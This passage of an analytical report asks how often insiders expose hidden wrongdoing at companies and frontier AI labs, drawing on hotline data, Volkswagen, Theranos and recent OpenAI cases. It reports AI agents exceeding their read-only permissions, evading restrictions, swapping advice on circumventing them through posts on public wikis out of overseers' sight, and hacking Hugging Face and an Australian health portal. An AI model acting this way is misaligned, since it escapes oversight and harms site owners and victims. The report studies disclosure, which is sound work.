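Larger organisations also make wrongdoing easier to report. In the 2026 data, 85% of organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 24% of smaller ones. In the 2018 edition of ACFE's *Report to the Nations*, tips uncovered 46% of frauds at organisations with a hotline and 30% at those without one. If those rates applied to the 2026 mix of organisations, the difference in hotlines alone would lead tips to uncover 44% of frauds at larger organisations and 34% at smaller ones, which is about two-thirds of the 2018 gap between the two groups. This probably overstates the effect of hotlines, because organisations that have them also tend to be large. Still, some of the apparent effect of headcount may come from reporting systems that a small lab could also set up.

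Hotlines may also speed up detection. According to ACFE, the typical fraud lasted 12 months at organisations that had a hotline and 17 months at those that didn't. But organisations with hotlines often had other controls as well, and the difference was even bigger for surprise audits, with the typical fraud lasting eight months at organisations that used them and 16 months at those that didn't.

Differences in who commits the fraud may also explain part of the gap. In the 2018 edition, an owner or executive was responsible for nearly 29% of frauds at small businesses but 16% at larger ones. An employee who catches the owner stealing may have no one more senior to report it to.

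### Whether each employee reports more

Hotline records allow a rough comparison of reports per employee across organisations of different sizes. The *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, covers 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. Organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees received a median of 3.27 reports per 100 employees in 2025. The median was roughly one per 100 in every larger size group.

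The apparent sharp fall in willingness to report is at least partly due to NAVEX including only organisations that received at least ten reports in the year. A company with 200 employees needs at least five reports per 100 employees to be counted, while a company with 10,000 needs only 0.1. This excludes small companies with low reporting rates, which raises the median for the small companies that remain.

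The cutoff matters much less above 2,500 employees, where the reporting rate varies little with size, even among employers with more than 100,000 staff. So a company with 20 times as many employees may get around 20 times as many reports. This is some evidence that people don't stop speaking up in very large organisations.

But we can't infer p from it, because reports per employee depend both on how often people see something wrong and on how often they report it. If employees of large companies saw twice as much misconduct but were half as likely to report each case, their reporting rate would be the same as everyone else's. Also, nearly half of the reports concerned workplace conduct, such as harassment and rudeness, and we can learn little from those about a secret that executives are trying to keep.

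Companies of similar size can also differ a great deal in how readily their employees report misconduct. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics in Large Companies* finds that, among companies with 90,000 or more employees, reporting improves where the ethical culture is strong. A lab's leaders can therefore influence p without changing N.

### Lists of famous whistleblowers

Most famous whistleblowers worked for very large organisations. The median employer in Beri and Baker's sample had about 38,000 staff, but the sample contains only successful reports, so we can't use it to calculate how often wrongdoing is exposed at large or small employers.

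The sample's bias towards famous cases could also exaggerate the effect of size. Suppose large and small employers each commit 1,000 serious wrongs, and insiders expose 5% in both groups. If half of the exposed cases at large employers become well known, but only a tenth of those at small employers do, a list of well-known cases will contain 25 from large employers and five from small ones. Large employers will make up 83% of the list, although size made no difference to the chance of exposure.

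### Volkswagen

We can't calculate a rate from individual cases either, but they can show who knew and how the truth came out. Volkswagen had nearly 600,000 employees when American regulators publicly accused it of cheating on emissions tests in September 2015. In 2006 its engineers had concluded that a new diesel engine couldn't meet US pollution limits and still appeal to customers. They used software that detected laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls up during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

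Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 plea agreement with American prosecutors that engineers had raised objections with a senior manager in 2006. The manager told them to continue and not to get caught. Their disclosure stayed inside the company, and the public did not find out for another nine years.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wasn't looking for fraud when it paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. Two were Volkswagens, and one of them exceeded the limit by up to 35 times. The third car, a BMW, generally met it. After the results came out in 2014, Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems. California's regulators kept testing, and American officials refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee,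 against instructions from superiors, told California's regulators about the software used to cheat. The company formally admitted the cheating about two weeks later.

Nobody has established how many people knew. About 40 employees destroyed documents as the investigation closed in, according to the plea agreement, but some of them may have learned of the fraud late, and others may have known without destroying anything. Suppose that 40 people knew for nine years and that each had a 0.2% chance of exposing the fraud in any year, roughly the figure from the corporate fraud records. If they decided independently, the chance that none of them exposed it would be 49%, or 3% if each person's annual chance were 1%.

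Volkswagen is therefore strong evidence that a company with hundreds of thousands of employees can keep a secret. But it isn't good evidence that size makes secrets easier to keep, because a long silence is unsurprising if only a few dozen people knew. The company's size may even have helped outsiders uncover the secret, since it sold so many diesel cars that researchers had good reason to test them and could easily get them.

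### Theranos

Theranos, a blood-testing company, had about 800 employees at its peak. It claimed its technology could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, and it began testing customers at Walgreens pharmacies in 2013. Its own device could perform only a small share of those tests, often unreliably, and the company secretly ran most of the others on other manufacturers' machines.

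Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, two recent graduates who worked there, saw the device fail quality checks. In 2014 Shultz wrote to New York's laboratory regulators under a false name and then took his concerns to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder. The company's president sent him a scathing reply. Shultz and Cheung soon resigned. Shultz's grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, was on the board but at first believed Holmes.

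The public learned of the problems about 18 months later. A pathologist who wrote a blog about the industry passed a tip to John Carreyrou, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. Carreyrou then spoke to Shultz, Cheung and the company's former laboratory director, who became a crucial source. Theranos threatened former employees with legal action, and Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. Cheung wrote to federal regulators in September 2015, and Carreyrou published his first story the next month. Inspectors later found that failures at the laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022.

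The case shows that junior employees can help to bring down a company without holding any power in it. Cheung and Shultz had both worked there for less than a year, which fits the earlier suggestion that newcomers may notice what longer-serving colleagues have come to accept. But a senior employee, the laboratory director, also helped, as did two outsiders, a blogger and a reporter. Cheung and Shultz left long before the public heard anything, so their first complaints are further examples of disclosures that didn't lead to exposure.

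Theranos doesn't show that small companies are easier to expose either. Although customers had been using its tests for only about two years when Carreyrou's story appeared, its finance chief had lost his job in 2006 after questioning whether demonstrations of the technology were honest. If we count from then, Theranos misled people for about nine years. Volkswagen, which had perhaps 750 times as many employees, misled people for the same length of time.

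Outsiders could also check Volkswagen's claims more easily than Theranos's. Anyone could rent a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust on the road. Doctors could compare a patient's Theranos results with another laboratory's, and some did, but they couldn't examine the device or see the failed quality checks, so Carreyrou needed insiders to learn about those.

Outsiders can test a model that a lab has released, as they tested the Volkswagen, but they can't see a test result that the lab hides, as with the Theranos quality checks. Even good measurements by outsiders weren't enough to make Volkswagen admit the cheating. It kept denying the truth for more than a year after the researchers published, and admitted it only when regulators could stop it from selling its next diesel models.

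## What has come out of frontier AI labs, and how

In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents left thousands of messages on public websites, and the company did not announce it. Outsiders could uncover this on their own, as they had with Volkswagen's emissions.

### The wiki incident

OpenAI had given the agents timed web research tasks. They were supposed to read websites without writing on them, but they found ways to write anyway. They used DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German site for programmers, as a message board where they swapped answers and shared advice on getting around their restrictions.

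The fullest account comes from four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. They counted roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki and about 1,000 more on other sites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). News outlets' figures for the wiki range from 15,000 to 18,000. The agents used more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher". The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

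*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline of the agents' activity on DSEwiki. They first posted on 24 May, and a moderator noticed and began cleaning up on 2 June. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits. On 21 June, someone on OpenAI's network in San Francisco started browsing the site. The edits stopped the next day, apart from a short burst at the start of July. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had found the posts and shut the agents down.

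OpenAI then said nothing in public about the wiki for nearly 11 weeks. During that time it published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and answered questions from members of Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, points out that OpenAI left the wiki out of both, although one of the questions was rather clearly about such incidents.

Von Arx and Slade Byrd found the posts in late August. The Hugging Face breach had made them wonder whether other agents had left traces on the web, and they asked an AI model what kinds of site to search. Stan (2026) notes in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that nobody had tipped them off. Reuters broke the story on 4 September in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day and said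 such events called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

Once people knew what the messages looked like, they found more. Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that within five days, six sets of investigators had traced the agents to more than ten other sites. Von Arx's group counted 23. OpenAI did not explain why it had kept the activity quiet. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DSEwiki and five other affected wikis, said the company had not contacted him, although DSEwiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

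### Who knew, and who talked

Only OpenAI knows how many of its employees had heard about the wiki. If the researchers are right, those employees included at least the people who browsed it on 21 June and the people who stopped the agents. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look harder at a wider pattern of agent activity, and that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

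Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. The Reuters story of 4 September describes resistance to a wider investigation, which is different from telling staff to stay silent, so Nolan's stronger claim deserves less weight. OpenAI's denial covers only the lawyers.

The dates also don't quite match. Somebody at OpenAI was looking at the wiki in June, but "weeks" before 4 September sounds more like August. Reuters' sources may have used the word loosely, or the engineers who stopped the agents may have treated the matter as a technical fault, so that senior officials heard about it only later. That would fit Vaughan's account of NASA, where a problem could become less visible as it was reported up the hierarchy, without anyone hiding it.

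The long silence is not surprising if only a few dozen people knew. This report earlier estimated that a person who knows of grave, hidden wrongdoing has a 0.1% to 1% chance per year of telling a journalist or outside group. At the top of that range, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of 50 people would do so in the 75 days between the first visit from OpenAI's network and the Reuters story. With 500 people, the chance would be 64%. Some of those who knew may also not have thought there was anything to report.

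Yet by the time Reuters published, at least four people had talked to its reporters. We don't know who approached whom, but someone who would never have started the story might still have been willing to confirm it. A tester who reports a hidden result takes a personal risk for perhaps a one in ten chance of exposing it. Once researchers have 17,000 posts and are about to publish, exposure is nearly certain, and a source can influence whether the public hears the company's version or a fuller one.

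The posts showed what the agents had done, and the visits from OpenAI's network suggested that somebody there had seen it. The sources added an account of an argument within the company about how far to investigate, which only insiders could describe. Headcount therefore matters in a way that the usual argument overlooks. A reporter who already has outside evidence needs only a few people to confirm the rest, and a large lab has more people to call.

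### A cover-up or a filing decision

OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what people intended, as a research question, and normally described such behaviour in research publications. It said it regarded the wiki posts as another example of something it had already documented, and that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry had a standard for reporting such incidents.

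There is a good argument for this. Willison could not see why OpenAI would try to cover up something when the evidence was on dozens of public websites. A company that wanted to hide the posts would at least have had a reason to ask the wikis' owners to delete them.

Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's omission of the German activity a cover-up, mainly because of the company's reply to Congress on 31 August. OpenAI told Reuters that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and wouldn't have belonged in a report on that breach. That could explain why the technical report doesn't mention it, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving the activity out of an answer to lawmakers who had asked about other incidents. Representative Pat Ryan, who signed the lawmakers' letter with Representative Greg Casar, said OpenAI had refused to answer that question.

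Filing the posts under research in June could have been an honest misjudgement. But by the end of August, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company and Congress was asking questions, so it is much harder to believe that nobody saw why the wiki mattered.

It is unclear whether OpenAI broke any rule. Nolan reports that no American law required it to disclose the incident. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, and the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. If OpenAI sent the report before 4 September, a regulator already knew about the incident by that date. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

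Benton (2026) reports that after the story broke, OpenAI promised to publish a framework for reporting misalignment, and members of the European Parliament urged the EU's AI Office to use its powers instead of relying on companies to report themselves. Von Arx thinks earlier disclosure would probably have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that seems doubtful because OpenAI already had the warning and did not act on it adequately. Publication would have helped only if outsiders had forced a change in the roughly two and a half weeks between the end of the main wiki activity and the start of the attack.

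### The breach that OpenAI announced

According to Willison, OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face on 19 July. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, from the office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, says OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. OpenAI had roughly the same number of employees during both incidents, so headcount can't explain why it announced this one within about two days and kept quiet about the other for nearly 11 weeks.

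OpenAI says it handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, which has an established reporting process, whereas the wiki incident fell under research. The difference between the victims probably mattered too. Hugging Face is a technology company whose engineers could investigate a break-in and publish what they found, so OpenAI could expect the news to come out whatever its own employees did. The wiki's moderator saw what looked like a flood of spam and deleted it.

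However, a lab can announce a breach promptly without revealing everything about it. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats described these warnings in a letter of 29 October, citing the *New York Times*, and complained that OpenAI's August reply to Congress had not mentioned them.

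These warnings were disclosures and, like those of the engineers at Volkswagen and NASA, they came in time to prevent harm but had no effect. The public heard about the warnings only after the breach led reporters to ask what had gone wrong.

Other victims waited longer to find out. CPO Magazine reported that an OpenAI agent hacked a national health portal in Australia in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister then made it public. Nolan reported that by early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misbehaviour by its agents. OpenAI may itself have discovered some of these incidents only when it went back through its records.

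### Three dismissals

Around 1 October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October they published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissal had damaged a culture in which staff could disagree openly about safety. They also urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models and to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

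OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In the statement, it accused the three of a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers regard the stated reasons as pretexts.

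Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

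It is still unclear what they shared. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information at the centre of the company's investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such details could help somebody break in, and a company can't check what was shared if the messages have disappeared. But investigators who want to know how agents escaped from a system may need to understand how it is built, and many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy. Without seeing the messages, nobody can tell whether this was a serious leak or a researcher doing his job.

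In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". They asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, why it considered this a reason to fire them, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Calling them whistleblowers assumes too much, because no hidden wrongdoing is known to have come out through them and they deny having leaked anything.

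The dismissals may still affect whether others speak. Employees now have reason to think that OpenAI may examine their phones, which makes a whistleblower easier to identify. This matters especially for the few people whose job is to talk to outside investigators, since they are among the best placed to notice if the company is misleading those investigators. OpenAI had also fired two researchers in 2024 for alleged leaks, and Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what those two had revealed either. Unless outsiders learn what somebody leaked, they can't judge whether a company is protecting its secrets or punishing its critics. Colleagues who don't know what was leaked will probably assume that any contact with outsiders is risky.

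### Objections and resignations

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had objected to a product launch, and the dispute is over whether the firing was retaliation. A product that a company plans to launch isn't a concealed act, so the case bears on how safe staff feel when they object, but not on whether they can keep a secret.

Resignations in protest are also easy to miscount as exposures of wrongdoing. PC Gamer reported that an OpenAI hardware leader named Kalinowski resigned in March 2026 over surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and weapons that could kill without human authorisation. Altman had already discussed the company's military work in public. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was likewise a warning and did not expose a hidden act. Both resignations show that some employees will give up a job at a leading lab over a matter of principle, but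 not that they would hand over a confidential test result.

Many people leave frontier labs without publicly accusing them of anything. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four people who had led work on safety, ethics or alignment at OpenAI and whose exits became known that summer. People leave for many reasons, and it would be wrong to assume that any of these four was hiding something. But as people leave, a lab's secrets become known to more former employees.

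### When insiders came first

In some earlier cases, an insider revealed something that outsiders had not found. In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this and reversed itself only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out in 2024, according to a letter to Altman from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan. OpenAI's exit agreements also became public that year through former employees.

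OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, so the secret about the India test began in a lab less than a tenth the size of the one that kept quiet about the wiki. This is weak evidence that small labs leak more, because the two cases differ in almost every other way. The India test left few traces that outsiders could recognise, so an insider had to reveal it, and it still took more than a year to come out.

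In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's written internal policy had let its chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with children and give false medical information. Cassidy (2025) cited the story in a letter to OpenAI. Reporters usually get internal rules from someone with access to them, though the rules can also surface in lawsuits. A written policy is hard to keep secret in a large company because many employees need to read it to do their jobs.

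Anthropic and OpenAI each announced an incident in which its own models had gone out of control, according to Common Dreams. Lawmakers had asked both companies for more information in August. Both replied, but neither reply was as transparent as the lawmakers had asked, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). So a lab can announce an incident itself and still leave outsiders unsure how much it has told them.

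The best example from a small lab is about gossip more than wrongdoing. In January 2026 Thinking Machines, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, fired one of its co-founders. Murati told staff the reason was "unethical conduct", and a technology publication soon reported this. OpenAI, which hired him, told its own staff in a memo that he had told Murati he was thinking of leaving. That memo also reached the press within two days (Fortune, 2026). Nobody has established which account is right. Anything a lab of any size tells its whole staff seems likely to get out quickly, but leaders hiding a failed test have no reason to tell everyone.

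| Matter | Time from event to public knowledge | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | At least 17 months | A former OpenAI employee |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Unknown | Former employees and the press |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Unknown | Reuters |
| Warnings about monitoring at OpenAI | Months | The *New York Times* |
| Posts on the German wiki | 15 weeks | Outside researchers |
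| Hugging Face breach | Less than two weeks | OpenAI |
| Hack of an Australian health portal | About three months | Australia's prime minister |

Most of these cases come from OpenAI, and none from Google DeepMind or xAI. The number of cases is a poor basis for ranking the labs. OpenAI may have had more to hide, but its staff may also talk more, and more reporters and lawmakers have been watching it since July. The wiki researchers were looking for AI agents in general, so they could have found another lab's. But many of the people who followed them searched for text or usernames that matched those on the German wiki, so they were unlikely to find anything except more of the same swarm.

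### The cases nobody has counted

We also can't use the table to calculate how often insiders expose secrets. Insiders were the first to expose two of OpenAI's secrets. That is a fifth of the total if the company has had ten secrets that serious, and a fiftieth if it has had 100. No one outside OpenAI knows which number is closer, and perhaps no one inside does either.

The wiki incident is a rare indication of what the public record may be missing. Until late August, anyone who trusted employees to reveal such things would have concluded from their silence that the agents had never taken over a website. Then a few people searched the web, and within days they and others had found more than ten affected sites. The same swarm left all these traces, so they don't show that insiders missed ten separate chances to speak. But although the company has thousands of employees, no insider is known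 to have told the public about any of the sites before outsiders did.

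## Lab structures that raise disclosure rates

A lab can change whom its testers tell and what they risk by telling, though it can't easily make them braver. Most of the measures below raise p, the chance that a person who knows will speak. A few raise K, the number of people who know, by letting somebody independent see the facts. This matters most when few people know, as when only nine have seen the failed weapons test.

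### Hotlines

The largest study of internal reporting systems, by the accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, covered more than 900 public companies. Their summary, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), reports that a one standard deviation increase in use of these systems, roughly the step from an average company to one in the top sixth, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

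Stubben and Welch think managers who hear about problems early can fix them. That is plausible, but well-run companies may simply both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Companies that used their internal reporting systems more were also more profitable, and those with weak corporate governance used them less.

The study is also weaker evidence for exposure than for disclosure. A manager who hears early about the failed test can stop the release or start hiding the result sooner, and either might lead to fewer lawsuits. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that companies with busier reporting systems were reported to regulators more often.

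A hotline can do harm if the people reported through it face no consequences. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory study, tested systems with mild, hesitant punishment for misconduct, which it describes as usual in practice. It also warns that a hotline can make a company look compliant when misconduct is common.

Reporting internally carries its own risk, because an employer can retaliate only if it knows about the report. About three-quarters of the people who won awards from the SEC had first reported inside their company, but so had 95% of those in the retaliation cases the agency documented, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). These figures describe different groups. If they described the same group, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer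 retaliation as those who went straight to the agency, but the true ratio could be much lower.

### What lab staff know about their own channels

Many lab employees wouldn't know where to report the failed test. Karl Koch, who runs AIWI, described its survey of lab insiders in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said 55% of respondents were unaware of a whistleblowing policy that their company claims to have. Most had received no training. About half had little confidence that they could judge whether a risk was serious, and over 90% couldn't name any organisation that supports whistleblowers.

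None of the respondents to AIWI's survey was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it. This unanimity suggests a small sample. AIWI also recruited partly through its own network, so people already worried about the subject are probably overrepresented. Its second survey, now running with Coventry University, includes questions that only lab employees should be able to answer.

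Even asking about the whistleblowing policy can feel dangerous. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, a former insider says managers were automatically notified when an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. A lab can easily fix this by requiring everyone to take the training, so that attending doesn't single anyone out.

### What the labs promise

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Anthropic published a partial one in December 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

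The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, scored nine companies' policies on 29 points, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. It gave zero wherever it had no information, so a low score can result from secrecy as well as from a bad policy.

| Company | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 |
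| OpenAI | 5.4 |
| Meta | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 |
| Alibaba, Mistral | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | 0.0 |

The differences among the top three mean little. OpenAI scores zero on the index for anonymous two-way communication, but its hotline offers this, according to company policy. Correcting that item would put OpenAI almost level with Anthropic.

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and provide an update within 30. For some kinds of complaint, it may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case. Staff may go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first.

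However, the policy treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. If a tester reported that executives had lied about the failed test, that could count as misconduct and lead to an investigation. If the executives had released the model without lying, the complaint would probably count as a safety concern, which gets a review that is explicitly not a formal investigation. The compliance team can end that review by concluding that the appropriate people made the decision, who in this example are the executives who hid the result.

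Anthropic's policy covers reports of breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing and safeguarding dangerous models. When AIWI reviewed it, reports went to the officer in charge of those rules, Jared Kaplan, or, if they concerned him, to the company's president. Both are co-founders, so an employee who suspects the founders has little reason to trust this channel. However, the Future of Life Institute gave the policy full marks for protecting people who report that the company has deceived outside evaluators, and gave OpenAI two out of ten.

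All nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work and for independent certification. A lab could help employees judge whether its hotline is safe by publishing how many reports it received, how many it upheld and how many of the people who reported still work there. More than half of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study publish statistics of some kind, according to AIWI.

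### Giving somebody the job

With a hotline, each tester can assume that a colleague has already called. A lab can prevent this by making a named person responsible for reporting every failed test.

The psychologist Thomas Moriarty showed how much asking someone to keep watch can matter in *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (1975). A researcher left a radio on a beach blanket, and another pretended to steal it. When the first researcher had asked a neighbour to watch the things, 95% of neighbours tried to stop the thief, compared with 20% when the researcher had only asked for a light. Stopping a stranger on a beach is much easier than reporting an employer, so a lab shouldn't expect anything like 95% of its staff to report wrongdoing.

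The duty could still help a lot. Suppose each of the nine people who know about the failed test has a 1% chance of reporting it to the board within a year. The chance that at least one of them does is 8.6%. If the lab gives one tester the duty and this raises that tester's chance to 50%, the overall chance rises to 54%. Even if the other eight then leave the matter entirely to that tester, the overall chance is 50%.

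But the executives may choose a loyal friend for the job. If that person stays silent and everyone else relies on them, the chance of disclosure falls to zero. Naming two people with different bosses would make this less likely. OpenAI's policy requires all managers to escalate concerns promptly, which is useful, but each manager may assume that another has done so.

The duty also requires someone to report to who wasn't involved in the decision. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, tested GPT-4 as an outsider before its release. He says he took his worries about the quality of the safety testing to OpenAI's board, and that the company then dismissed him from the project. Koch says insiders at one lab are still unsure whether they may approach the board. OpenAI's policy lets the compliance team pass a safety concern to a board committee, but AIWI found no route for an employee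 to take it there directly.

A board that asks for a list of every failed test at each meeting doesn't have to rely on staff to volunteer the information. Somebody then has to put the weapons test on the list or knowingly leave it off. Mandatory reports to a government work the same way, and they also inform someone outside the lab. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body when a model exceeds OpenAI's own limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind said it aims to inform the authorities in some such cases.

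Reporting duties fail when staff can decide that an event doesn't count, as when OpenAI treated the wiki incident as research. A fixed test score is therefore a better trigger for reporting than a word like "serious". But if the duty is very broad, officials may receive thousands of trivial reports and miss the one about the weapons test.

### Pooling reports

Some people would report wrongdoing if they knew they wouldn't be the only one. *Information Escrows* (Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, 2012) proposes that a person deposit a complaint with a trusted third party, who passes it on only if somebody else deposits a matching one. The proposal was aimed particularly at sexual harassment, where a lone accuser often faces disbelief. Psst, a non-profit for technology workers, runs an encrypted "digital safe" on a similar principle. Workers can deposit what they know, and its lawyers can look for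 others with the same concern.

Suppose each person who knows about the failed test has a 1% chance per year of reporting it alone. In the last two columns below, everyone instead uses an escrow that needs two matching deposits.

| People who know | Chance of a report without an escrow | Escrow, if each has a 5% chance of depositing | Escrow, if each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
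| 9 | 8.6% | 7.1% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 26% | 61% |

With nine people, the escrow helps only if it makes each of them nearly six times as willing to come forward. With three, it makes a report slightly less likely, even if each person is ten times as willing. Someone who would have spoken alone may also deposit a complaint and wait for a match that never comes. A time limit, after which the depositor has to decide whether to go ahead alone, would reduce this problem.

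Being one of two also lowers how much a tester must value exposure to justify speaking. The tester in the earlier example, with a one in ten chance of success, had to value it at $6 million. If two matching accounts succeed three times in ten, that threshold falls to $2 million. The chance of finding a match doesn't affect the threshold, because without a match the tester achieves nothing and suffers no retaliation. The threshold falls because two accounts are more credible than one, and it would fall further if the lab were less willing to punish two people than one.

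Compartmentalization makes it difficult to match complaints in an escrow. One tester may describe a bad result and another a missing retest, and somebody has to realise that the two are related. An executive who suspected that someone had complained could also deposit a fake complaint to find out who. Lawyers who check each depositor's identity can make that harder, but the depositors then have to trust the lawyers. Nobody has tested an escrow at an AI lab, so the case for it is mostly theoretical.

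### Paying for information

*Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, explains that the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. For the tester who expects to lose $600,000 and has a one in ten chance of success, a $6 million reward would offset that expected loss even without a moral motive. To pay that much, the SEC would have to collect $20 million at its top rate or $60 million at its lowest.

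A reward also weakens the volunteer's dilemma, because people who leave the report to somebody else don't get paid. Without a reward, the chance that anybody spoke fell towards 50% as the group grew. If the expected reward makes up for half of what a person loses by speaking, that limit rises to 75%. If it makes up for the whole loss, everyone should speak.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often pays them for it, than in other industries. This is still the best evidence that rewards increase disclosure, but health care differs in many other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

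Two studies offer evidence against critics' worry that rewards attract weak or false claims. Dyck and colleagues found no increase in frivolous suits. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied the same law in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), using differences in how generously American appeals courts treated whistleblowers. Where the expected payment rose, people filed more lawsuits, the government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlements. If the extra money had mainly attracted bad claims, those shares should have fallen.

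Tips cost less to file than lawsuits, so they can be a bigger nuisance. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. A regulator can filter out repeated tips from two people fairly easily, but an AI regulator with a few technical staff would struggle to assess thousands of plausible complaints about model behaviour.

The SEC programme would cover a hidden weapons test only if concealing it broke securities law, for instance by misleading investors. California's frontier AI law offers no reward and caps fines at $1 million per violation. SEC awards are also unpredictable, falling from about $255 million in 2024 to $60 million in 2025. Koch points out that someone who goes public before filing with the SEC can lose the right to be paid, so a reward can delay public exposure.

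### Outside assessors

An outside assessor who can read a lab's records adds to K without being employed by the lab. Assessors may also recognise wrongdoing that staff have come to accept, as the researchers from METR and Redwood seem to have done after the Hugging Face breach.

Auditors' independence depends on who chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there normally picked and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

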